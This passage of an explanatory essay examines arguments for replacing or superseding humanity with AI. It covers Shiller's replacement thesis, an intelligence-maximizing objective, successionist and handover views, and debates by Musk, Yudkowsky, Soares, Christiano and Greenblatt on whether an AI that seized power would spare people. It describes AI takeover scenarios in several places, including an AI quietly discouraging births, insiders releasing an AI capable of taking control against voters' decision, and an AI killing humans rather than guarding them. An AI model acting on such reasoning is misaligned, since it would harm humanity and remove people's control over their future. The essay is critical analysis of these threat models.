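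These provisos make the thesis far less alarming, but they also make it unlikely that humanity would die out, because many people will have children if everyone remains free to. The loss would not obviously be small, either. A woman who had looked forward to grandchildren loses something important if she never has any, even if she lives comfortably to 95. It is too early to know whether artificial descendants could make up for this, because that depends on how people would come to feel about them.

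In a footnote, Shiller considers it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life, because this would end the suffering of wild animals and free their resources for artificial creatures.

Shiller then answers several objections. One is that imperfection is good for us, because a life without obstacles would be shallow. He agrees that obstacles can make a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that financial stability will mean more to them later. And if some difficulty is good, designers could give artificial minds gambling problems, or neuroses that usually make them fail when they look for love. This reply works if we accept his premise that designers can give artificial minds any trait they like.

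Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that evolution didn't make human bodies easy to repair, and that many psychological faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so it will probably be easier to start from scratch. That is a prediction about the pace of medicine, and advanced AI might prove it wrong. His other reply is more robust. Even perfect humans would need food and living space, and people have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. Artificial minds that don't need organic food could support far more good lives with the same resources. (He also thinks that they could be more diverse than humans.)

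Shiller accepts that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he suggests three ways to do so. They could doubt that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created one, which he calls "a very reasonable stance". They could hold that humans have some value that nothing else can replace. Or they could deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers an extreme view.

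### Replacing people one at a time

Shiller's argument depends on a principle about what we should do for future generations, but we can reach a similar conclusion just by comparing populations. According to a principle called *Beneficent Replacement*, we make any population better if we replace a happy human in it with ten digital minds, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing, and leave everyone else as they are. These digital minds are super-beneficiaries, and we assume that ten of them can live on the resources of one human.

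Suppose a world has 100 happy humans. One replacement leaves 99 humans and 10 digital minds, and a second leaves 98 humans and 20 digital minds. After 100 replacements, there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. The principle applies to every replacement, including the last, so each world is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the world without humans is the best.

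Most of the standard formulas accept every step. Suppose each human has a wellbeing of 10 and each digital mind has 1,000.

| Formula | One human adds | Ten digital minds add |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian view, using square roots | 3.2 | 316 |
| Prioritarian view, ignoring wellbeing above 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Critical-level view, with a threshold of 5 | 5 | 9,950 |

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Taking the square root of each individual's wellbeing before adding it up has this effect. It reduces the digital minds' advantage from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100, which is still large. A prioritarian could go further and ignore any wellbeing above the human maximum, here 10, but ten minds at the maximum still count for more than one. Someone who was never born isn't badly off, so prioritarians don't give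 them special weight.

Average happiness also rises with every step, because each step replaces one of the least happy individuals with ten of the happiest. It starts at 10, reaches about 101 after the first replacement, and ends at 1,000.

A critical-level view would reject a replacement only if its threshold were above 1,110. Even the digital minds would then fall below the threshold, so the view would count every life in the example as a loss, including lives a hundred times as good as a happy human's. It would also rank an empty world above all the others, which makes it a poor defense of humanity.

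The conclusion doesn't depend much on how impressive the digital minds are. On the total view, ten minds with a wellbeing of 1.01 each would be enough to replace a human with a wellbeing of 10. On the average view, that trade would not be justified, though replacing humans with super-beneficiaries would be.

Some views reject Beneficent Replacement. They include strict versions of the *person-affecting view*, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Another is a theory that gives extra weight to whichever group has less wellbeing. The chain also leaves open how each human goes missing. For example, a farmer might die of old age, and ten digital minds might be started instead of her grandson being born.

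### Intelligence in place of wellbeing

The same chain of reasoning works for T with much weaker assumptions. In the earlier example with fixed costs, 50 machines could replace each human, and they wouldn't have to be smarter or happier than the human, or even conscious.

This removes the need for most of Shiller's assumptions. He had to assume that his artificial creatures would have every morally relevant trait, while T requires only that they score well on some measure of intelligence. Doubt that machines can be conscious is a good reason to reject Shiller's conclusion, but it is irrelevant to T.

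T also removes the premise about better lives. Shiller asks humans to step aside for the sake of others who will be glad to exist. Under T, the ranking would be the same even if the successors felt nothing or were in constant pain. If nobody benefits from humanity's disappearance, it is hard to see why stepping aside would be decent.

The most dangerous change is that T puts no limit on how much people alive now can be made to sacrifice. Shiller's provisos follow largely from his condition that the sacrifice be small. Without that condition, each proviso only lowers the total. Shiller defends only fading out, which T tends to rank below killing with replacement, as in the earlier test cases. A gentle decline over many generations widens the gap, because every new human also uses resources that machines could use. If the woman of 40 in the earlier example has a son who lives to 80, his life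 lowers the total by another 39,200 points.

A designer could add the provisos to T as side constraints. The AI would then be unable to kill or force anyone, but it would still gain from every child who was never born. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to nothing in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. If each were a tenth of the size, it would take about ten generations, or 300 years. The AI would have reason to prefer the faster decline, and even more reason to prefer that nobody had children at all. Without using force in the usual sense, it might invent artificial companions more appealing than any spouse, let housing for families become very expensive, or persuade people that having children is selfish.

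Accepting T also rules out the ways Shiller offers his readers to avoid the conclusion. Doubts about artificial consciousness don't help. The idea that humans have irreplaceable value contradicts T, under which a mind's value depends only on its score. Denying that we owe anything to future generations doesn't help either, because T ranks futures regardless of what anyone owes. Opponents have to reject T itself, but this is much easier than rejecting the value of wellbeing, which is by definition good for whoever has it. Replacing wellbeing with intelligence makes the conclusion harsher and gives people less reason to accept it.

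### Who holds successionist views

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay that criticizes successionism, divides successionists into two camps. Utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and might prefer AIs to humans because AIs could have more of it. Accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. The essay counts Guillaume Verdon, who blogs as beff, among the accelerationists.

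They also include Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". On other occasions he called succession to AI inevitable and said that we should not resist it. Whether humans hold the universe back depends on what makes a universe good. If T is the standard, they do so whenever a machine could use their resources more efficiently. If human lives are part of what makes a universe good, they might never do so.

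Sutton's remark makes extinction acceptable under a condition, but Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly went further. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, attributes to him the claim that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Those words alone don't imply that humans should disappear, but according to AI Frontiers, Page argued to Musk that AIs should replace them.

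Michael Druggan, then an employee of Musk's company xAI, was more explicit. Torres reports that Druggan wanted humanity to build a "worthy successor" and thought that if it took our bodies apart to build data centers, we should "accept that fate". Shiller had deliberately excluded killing people to replace them. Torres says that Musk quickly fired Druggan. In an announcement quoted by AI Frontiers, Druggan blamed posts about "my stance on AI philosophy". The AI Frontiers essay suggests that other accelerationists keep quiet for this reason, which would make them hard to count.

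Torres thinks Musk now shares Druggan's view, because Musk posted in October that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". This seems to go too far, since the post doesn't endorse killing anyone and Musk said in December that humans should not give way to digital intelligence. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Torres also quotes, makes the more modest point that boot loaders "exist to be replaced", and the metaphor does fit humanity fading out.

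The prevalence of these views is largely guesswork. An AI Frontiers essay cites two estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks about 5% of AI professionals believe that humans should accept extinction as the usual fate of a species because AI will be fitter for survival. He thinks about 10% believe that AI will be "morally superior to humans" and that the universe will be better if it replaces us entirely. The essay doesn't explain how he arrived at these figures, and they shouldn't be added together because somebody could hold both views.

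### Whether utilitarians are the greater danger

AI Frontiers argues that utilitarians threaten humanity more than accelerationists do. Utilitarians seem to be more common among the leaders of AI companies, and their theory sounds compassionate, so they can promote it openly and persuade more people.

The second reason is plausible. The first relies on Critch's figures, which don't really support it, because they cover AI professionals in general rather than leaders. Also, someone who expects AI to be morally superior may not be a utilitarian. They might just think that AI will be more honest and less cruel than we are.

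The essay also points to links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. Some of these links are marriages and a house that people shared in 2016, but people who live together often disagree about ethics. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

Suppose voters decide to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge of everything. Utilitarians at an AI company might think this decision would prevent an enormous number of happy digital lives from existing. They might then release an AI capable of taking control, even at some risk of human extinction, because they think the possible gain is so large.

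AI Frontiers sees a sign of this attitude in a distinction that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, sometimes used. "X-risk" meant a threat to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI, while "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and happy AIs spread across the galaxy, that would count only as an hx-risk catastrophe. The distinction is harmless, and any discussion of successionism needs something like it, but the worry is about people who care only about x-risk.

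The possibility that the AI has no feelings is, by itself, a weak utilitarian objection to releasing it. If success would produce 1,000 times as much wellbeing as a future under human control, and failure would produce none, releasing the AI has the higher expected total wellbeing as long as the chance of success is above one in a thousand.

A better reply is that there is no hurry. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to understand AI minds would use only a millionth of it, so the wait is worthwhile even if it raises the chance of success very slightly. This gives utilitarians a strong reason to leave humans in charge for now, but not forever. The reason would be much weaker in the essay's scenario if the utilitarians believed that the voters' decision was permanent.

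Utilitarians can also criticize the rival theory that AI Frontiers recommends, which Hendrycks (2026) proposed in *Eigenism* in June. An Eigenist judges an outcome by the sum Σ c·w, where w is each individual's wellbeing and c is how closely that individual is connected to the Eigenist. Connection is measured by how much of the Eigenist's own pattern of information the individual shares. Strange digital minds would have a low c, so the theory is supposed to rule out replacing people with them.

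The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that Eigenism has problems with replacement too. The theory divides concern among copies, so each of two identical minds gets half. If a man had many clones, killing them and creating one unique person with a life barely worth living could therefore be an improvement. If copies of ten billion happy people existed elsewhere, killing the ten billion without replacing them could be neutral. The post also objects that the theory makes similarity the reason to care about one's own children, so a father should save a stranger's child over his own if the stranger's child is more like him. These objections to Eigenism are serious, but they don't show that utilitarianism is right, because both theories could be wrong.

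The post also separates the question of which of two worlds is better from the question of whether to replace one with the other. Utilitarians can object that a real transition might involve terror, war and irreversible mistakes, though most of these harms would disappear if an AI could make the transition quick and painless.

AI Frontiers suggests that once AI can do more of the work of developing AI, the US government should block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. It says that the vast majority of the public rejects their worldview, but gives no figures. It also says that effective altruists lead AI alignment work at several of these companies, so the policy could remove many of the people trying to make AI safe. It would be more sensible to check the values of the companies' models than the philosophy of their employees.

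### From replacement to handover

The argument has since shifted toward who should be in control. In November, Williams accused the effective altruism movement of being too open to handing the future to AI (*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026). *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines *handoverism* as the belief that humanity should give control to an extremely powerful AI, which would then decide the direction of our species. Handoverists don't necessarily want humans to disappear. Their view is closer to crowding out, in which humans survive but other minds make nearly all the decisions.

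Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover. Williams doubts this because of Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Like Critch's figures, this is one person's estimate, but it measures something different, since a person can want AI to govern well and still be horrified by human extinction.

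Some arguments for handover are about moral judgment. AI Frontiers quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who thinks that "philosophically reflective AIs" are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. It also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As the essay acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

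Adelstein's argument assumes that the AI would be free to act on what it learned, but an AI with T as its fixed objective would not be. Handing control to such an AI would lead to humanity's replacement even if nobody wanted it, unless the AI had its own reason to keep humans.

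## Would such an AI keep humans for its own reasons?

T doesn't protect people for their own sake, but an AI might still keep them because they were useful, as a farmer keeps a working dog. Musk's main defense of his proposal is an argument of this kind, which he made to Patel in roughly these steps.

1. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it.
2. Humanity is more interesting than what would be there without it. Musk loves Mars but called it "kind of boring" compared with Earth, because it has a bunch of rocks.
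3. Eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a few extra robots or solar cells. In exchange, the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how it might have developed.
4. Humans have done something similar. They could exterminate all chimpanzees, but they have made protected zones for them instead.

This argument starts from an AI whose goal is understanding. An AI that maximized T would care about what it learned from humans only if that helped it build or run more minds. For example, knowing how people fall in love might be fascinating but useless for designing a better chip.

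The first step is doubtful even for an AI that wants to understand the universe, because it might test hypotheses without anything like curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* points out that chess programs win without any drive to win. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. On the same site, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* treats the belief that AIs would inevitably value novelty as one of several mistaken reasons to expect humanlike feelings in them.

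### Rocks are the wrong comparison

When Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that they are not as interesting as what the AI could turn them into. Mowshowitz makes the same objection. An AI that maximizes something has to compare humans with every other use of the same resources. Rocks are among the least impressive of those uses, so being more interesting than rocks doesn't give the AI enough reason to keep humans.

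Mowshowitz adds that an AI trying to understand where humanity will go could make that very easy to predict by ensuring that humanity goes nowhere.

The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an earlier and more exact version of Musk's idea, an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for everything it observed. He expected such an AI to value humans because they produce science and art, and simplicity matters in both. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from the book's website, recounts a counterexample Yudkowsky gave him after a talk in 2009. The AI could build devices that turn a short number, called a seed, into a long stream of random-looking digits, and then reveal the seed. If the seed has 20 digits and the stream has a billion, the AI gets a billion puzzling observations and then an explanation that fits on one line. It could repeat this far faster than humans could produce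 symphonies or theorems.

Scott Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a similar flaw. His blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), which responds to an earlier statement of Musk's argument, gives the example of an AI whose curiosity depends on complexity. Humans are more complex than moon rocks, but by some mathematical definitions random noise is more complex than humans.

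Even if such an AI put humans first initially, it might not continue to. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber said that AIs will be fascinated by life until they understand it, and will then find other AIs more interesting. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compared this to frogs, which are mostly interested in other frogs. He found it reassuring, because people don't set out to kill ants just for being less intelligent. His argument is nearly the opposite of Musk's, since it relies on the AI's lack of interest in humans. Ants have done well enough under human indifference, but builders still destroy some anthills because they don't check for them before pouring a foundation.

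### Samples, records and experiments

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might even forbid people to have children, because children would complicate matters.

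Researchers have occasionally built colonies where rats could be extremely happy, to see what would happen. Alexander says that once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

His scenarios are guesses, but the same problem arises with any AI that wants information from people, because it has no further use for them once it has the information. It might scan everyone's brain and keep the scans. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* makes a similar point about an AI that values humans as part of its own history. Such an AI might be satisfied with a digital record of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

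Musk could answer, correctly, that a record doesn't show how humanity will develop. If people turn out to be too unpredictable to simulate, the AI would need living ones, but it wouldn't need eight billion. Pollsters learn a good deal about a large country by questioning a thousand people, and a few isolated towns might teach the AI most of what it wanted to know. A careful experimenter would also want to run history more than once, under different conditions.

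In the same interview, Musk speculated that we may be living in a simulation. He reasoned that whoever runs it would shut down any version that became boring, as people do with their own simulations, so humanity has to stay interesting to keep it running. If interested observers behave this way, people would be unwise to trust their lives to an AI that keeps them because it finds them interesting.

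Curiosity also doesn't make anyone kind. Patel pointed out that physicists made discoveries while working for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Musk said that people stuck in a system do their physics within it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said was nearly executed for saying he would rather go to the Moon than make weapons. But von Braun did build the weapons, so the example seems to support Patel.

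### Chimpanzees, horses and bees

Patel first brought up chimpanzees, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Musk mentioned the protected zones, and Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that an AI "with the right values" would care about expanding human civilization. He may be right, but then the AI would protect people because of its values rather than its curiosity.

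Protected zones are weak evidence for Musk's argument. Chimpanzees are endangered, and many of the people who fight for their reserves care about the animals themselves. People who wanted chimpanzees mainly to learn from them often kept them in laboratories, and a government that valued the reserves only for their timber would log them.

Soares makes a similar point about horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. An AI that liked having humans around would keep them too, but T doesn't include any such preference.

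Bees are a better example for Musk's argument. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* notes that humans could eradicate bees as a nuisance but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate plants. So a much weaker species can survive purely because it is useful. But bees are safe for this reason only while humans have no cheaper way to pollinate crops. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into something more useful to it than the person.

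Even if the AI set up reserves for humans, it would still be crowding them out. Chimpanzees have no say in where the boundaries of their reserve run or whether someone builds a road through it. People living on such terms might be comfortable, but they would have lost control over where they lived and perhaps over how many children they had.

### Variety as a reason to keep humans

Musk's best reply to Patel was that scope matters as well as scale. If the thousandth identical robot adds very little, an AI might do better to keep some humans. T itself doesn't discount repetition, but a designer could change the formula so that each kind of mind has diminishing value:

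S = √Q₁ + √Q₂ + … + √Qₖ

Here Q₁ is the total intelligence of all minds of the first kind, Q₂ that of the second kind, and so on for k kinds. Because of the square roots, four times as many minds of one kind are worth only twice as much.

In the earlier example with fixed costs, the AI can support either 5,000 machines or 100 humans, each with an intelligence of 10, so under T it keeps no humans. Under S, the machines alone score √50,000, or 223.6, while the best mixture, 4,900 machines and two humans, scores 225.8. Rewarding variety therefore protects only two of the 100 humans whom the same resources could support.

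Mowshowitz asks why an AI seeking variety wouldn't make the AIs different from each other. Suppose it can design ten kinds of machine, all equally efficient. Dividing the resources evenly among them gives a score of 707.1. Replacing 50 of the machines, five of each kind, with one human lowers the score to 706.7, so the AI would no longer keep even one human.

A larger budget would help, because even a small share of it could support many people. If the AI used this formula to divide the Sun's whole output, humans would get at least as much energy as the sunlight that now falls on Earth until there were more than about 44 million kinds of machine. But S rises with every new kind, so the AI would have a reason to go past 44 million. It could also save resources by replacing people with simulated humans, if those counted as the same kind of mind.

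Shiller considered variety as an objection to his own argument for replacing humanity. Someone might want to preserve humans for the same reason as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales, even if other creatures would have better lives in their place. He gives several replies:

- Humans differ from each other only within fairly narrow limits, since they share a body plan and many of the same goals. Designers could give artificial minds far more variety with the same resources.
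- If natural variety matters more than artificial variety, humans have been very bad for it. It might be better to support an artificial population on some of the Earth's resources and return the rest to nature.
- It may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more diverse.
- If the human species is worth preserving for its own sake, small communities with a token number of people would probably be enough.

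T leaves no room for the reply about fairness, but the others apply to Musk's version too. The last is the most damaging, because it holds even if no machine could replace what humans add to the variety of the world. Many people would agree that humanity's actual languages, families and history are precious and that newly designed ones would be no substitute, but that is a reason to value these things for themselves. Valuing only variety gives no reason to prefer them to new ones that are equally unusual.

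### The cost of sparing Earth

Musk is right that a large AI civilization would gain very little by eliminating humanity. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, Schmidhuber says AIs will realize that most resources are in space. Some effective accelerationists conclude that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

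Yudkowsky argued against this conclusion in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson shell. Leaving a gap to let sunlight through to Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the energy it collects. For Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion at the time, the same fraction would be about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that is no reason to expect him to spend it on something he doesn't want.

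Yudkowsky adds that if the AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs roughly 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Much of the essay argues that AI companies will build AIs that pursue their goals this relentlessly, because such AIs can solve harder problems and earn more money. Readers can doubt this about AI in general, but a strict maximizer of T is relentless by definition. Sparing Earth would lower its total by less than half a billionth, but it would still choose the higher total.

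A better version of Musk's argument would start from how little sunlight the AI would give up by sparing Earth. If studying living humans made the rest of the AI's civilization even half a billionth more productive, the gain would make up for the sunlight they use. That might well be true for a while. But Yudkowsky also imagines trying to get the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. In the same way, the AI wouldn't spare the whole Earth for information it could get from brain scans or a small colony.

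The figure of one part in 2.2 billion also assumes that the shell is finished. The AI would start on Earth, where people occupy much of the land it could build on, and it could use early resources to get more. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even so, a month of the Sun's full output is as much energy as Earth receives in about 180 million years, and all of that energy would count toward T.

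The AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years, and that the theoretical limit on how much a computer can calculate depends on its mass. If the AI took the Sun apart, it couldn't keep Earth lit by leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun, and would have to light the planet some other way.

Humans might also interfere with such an AI. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, co-author of the paper on super-beneficiaries, replied that several superintelligent police officers per human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. Shulman is probably right about an AI that already controls the solar system. The humans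 it guarded would survive but have little freedom to do anything the AI disliked.

An AI that was still fighting for control might not be able to keep humans. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction, because he thinks humans would resist.

### Whether trade would protect people

Some people hope that humans could get their sunlight by trading with the AI. They appeal to the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and exchanges 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only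 45.

This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep living and working in Sylvania whatever happens. They spend their 45 hours making 45 hot dogs, but Freedonians could make 75 in the same time. If Freedonia could take over Sylvania's land and send its own workers there, it might gain more than it does from trade. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. In the earlier example, a human uses resources that could run 50 machines, so to justify using them she would have to sell the AI something worth as much as the work of all 50.

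When Yudkowsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter objected that he hadn't shown that taking resources would be easier for an AI than trading for them, since people might fight back. Others answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could kill everyone with almost no effort. Both could be right at different times. While the AI still depends on human factories and power plants, trade may well be its easiest option. Trade probably won't be the easiest option once there is a million times as much machine intelligence as human intelligence, as Musk expects.

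### Whether slight concern would be enough

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more promising case for human survival. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature or honoring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilization that created it.

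He still thinks there is about an even chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He mainly worries that AIs fighting each other would take whatever they needed to win, even if they would have spared people in peacetime.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs which had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient, was racing against other AIs, or never got around to something that mattered so little to it. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover and puts the chance of human extinction at 25%, though he acknowledges that these figures are guesses. An AI with only slight concern for humans might also do no more than keep them alive in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans.

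Commenters on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about Arnault too. One said that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have. If Arnault had taken over someone's tiny company and made a fortune from it, the commenter argued, he would probably agree to pay the former owner a pension of $77 a year to keep them from starving. Another pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, which is over a million times $77, though he chose the causes himself. A third said that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, but the oxygen that person needed would cost more than that once the AI started taking the Earth apart.

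Christiano's argument depends on AIs having many preferences, as people do, so that a little kindness is likely to be among them. His argument gives some hope if developers try to instil T and fail. But an AI that followed T exactly would have no other preferences, not even a slight concern for humans.

Someone else might care about humans and offer the AI something in exchange for sparing them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens might do this if the AI met them as it spread through space. An AI that maximized T would accept if what they offered could produce more intelligence than it would lose by sparing humans. But nobody knows whether such aliens exist, and the AI would already have to expect to meet them when it decided what to do with Earth. The aliens might also accept something less than living people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them buying a copy of the AI's records and using it to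 run digital humans, for reasons of their own.

An AI that learned T imperfectly might care slightly about people, but it might also pick up other human preferences. One LessWrong commenter asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind wouldn't also be one-trillionth cruel and enjoy power over others.

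## Alternatives that change whose good counts

An AI that followed T exactly would have no lasting reason to keep humans, so anyone who wants people to survive needs a different objective. A designer could still have the AI rank possible futures and aim for the best, but change whose good counts in the ranking or how heavily it counts. Person-affecting views, a fixed list of beneficiaries, group prioritarianism and Eigenism all do this. They count wellbeing, or people's own opinions of the future, instead of intelligence. Counting wellbeing helps because a machine that feels nothing no longer outranks a person, but it isn't enough, since a plain sum of wellbeing also favors replacing humans once very happy digital minds are possible.

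### Person-affecting views

People who hold person-affecting views often say that they favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On the philosopher Thornley's more exact definition, these are views on which how much someone's welfare matters depends on whether she exists yet (her temporal status) or whether she would exist whatever we chose (her modal status). Singer's prior-existence view is one example.

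Strong versions hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some individual. Weak versions treat being better for someone as one important way an outcome can be better, but allow other considerations, such as total wellbeing, to outweigh it.

Weak versions don't rule out replacement. Suppose one counts the wellbeing of existing people 100 times as heavily as that of new ones. If ten digital minds with a wellbeing of 1,000 each replace a human with a wellbeing of 10, the human counts for 1,000 and the digital minds for 10,000. With a larger multiplier, the digital minds would have to be happier or more numerous to outweigh the human, and only an infinite multiplier would always protect the human.

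Under strong versions, the replacement is not an improvement. The digital minds would otherwise not have existed, so they are not better off than they would have been, and nobody else gains.

A strong view has to call the two worlds incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose a world with only humans were exactly as good as one that also contains a digital mind named Ada. Making Ada happier would improve her world, since it would be good for her and bad for nobody, so her world would then be better than the human one. But it wouldn't be better for anybody, because Ada doesn't exist in the human world and can't be better off than she would be there, and a strong view rules out a world being better without being better for somebody.

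Incomparability spreads further when existing people lose something. Take three futures for a woman and a machine:

| Future | The woman's wellbeing | The machine's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | never exists |
| B | 51 | 1 |
| C | 49 | 1,000 |

B seems better than A, because the woman gains and nobody loses. C seems better than B, because the machine gains 999 and the woman loses only 2. So C should be better than A. But C is worse for the woman than A and better for nobody, so on a strong view it can't be better. The cleanest way to avoid this contradiction is to call outcomes incomparable whenever they contain different individuals.

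That escape protects people very badly. If an AI killed everyone and started a single new program, the result would contain an individual who otherwise wouldn't exist, so it wouldn't count as worse than leaving everyone alone. The ranking would give the AI no guidance, so anything else in its design, such as a preference left over from training, could determine its choice.

The AI could also get around a strong view in two steps. First, it could create a billion digital minds, which under this view is neither better nor worse if it leaves nobody worse off. Second, once those minds exist, they can gain or lose too, so an AI that adds up gains and losses among existing individuals would start moving resources from humans to them.

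The view offers almost nothing to later generations. A grandchild who is never born loses nothing, and neither does an AI that nobody builds. A strong version of the view therefore gives no reason to prefer future humans to future AIs. It also gives no reason to object if humanity gradually dies out while the people alive today stay comfortable.

### The non-identity problem

The same indifference causes the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views, the *non-identity problem*. It arises when a choice affects both how well future people live and which people they are, as in Shiller's climate example and Parfit's case of the woman who won't wait three months to conceive. If the worse energy policy benefits everyone alive now, it is worse for nobody, because those who later suffer from it would not otherwise exist. On a strong view, the policy therefore can't be worse overall. It can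 be on a weak view, which also counts the total, but counting the total makes replacement permissible again.

*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues against every version of the person-affecting view. Narrow views let us create the worse off of two possible people, and in one case the paper describes, they imply at least one of three implausible verdicts. Wide views require us to create the better off person, but they have a problem when the choice is split into two steps. Suppose an AI can start a mind with a wellbeing of 20 today and decide tomorrow whether to start a different one with a wellbeing of 80. If it starts only the first, it has done nothing forbidden on either day, since people are free not to create anyone. Yet a wide view would have forbidden the same outcome if the AI had chosen between the two minds directly.

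Pummer (2024) offers a newer version in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, where the reasons for and against an act depend wholly on what could be said from the points of view of particular individuals. This might help with the climate example, because people who suffer from the heat could object to the policy that caused it. It seems to help less against replacement, because humans who are never born have no point of view and digital minds that never suffer would have little to complain about.

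Digital minds also make it harder to tell who already exists because, as Thornley points out, the answer can depend on questions of personal identity. If an AI scans a living woman's brain and runs a thousand copies, each copy might be her, a new person, or something in between. If the copies count as her, their happiness is that of an existing person, and the AI can multiply whichever people take the fewest resources to run.

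Even when it is clear who exists, counting only those people can favor enormous risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. Haggstrom notes in *Full speed ahead* that some of Bostrom's calculations favor launching at once with a 95% chance of doom. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, and a superintelligence would either kill her immediately or give her 1,000 more years. A 5% chance of success gives her 50 expected years, more than the 40 she would have without it. Bostrom is open about leaving out future generations, but an AI with a person-affecting objective would leave them out too, and it might take that gamble for everyone without asking.

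### A fixed list of beneficiaries

The contradiction between the three futures disappears if somebody decides in advance whose good counts. If only the woman's good counts, B is best, A is second and C is worst, whatever happens to the machine.

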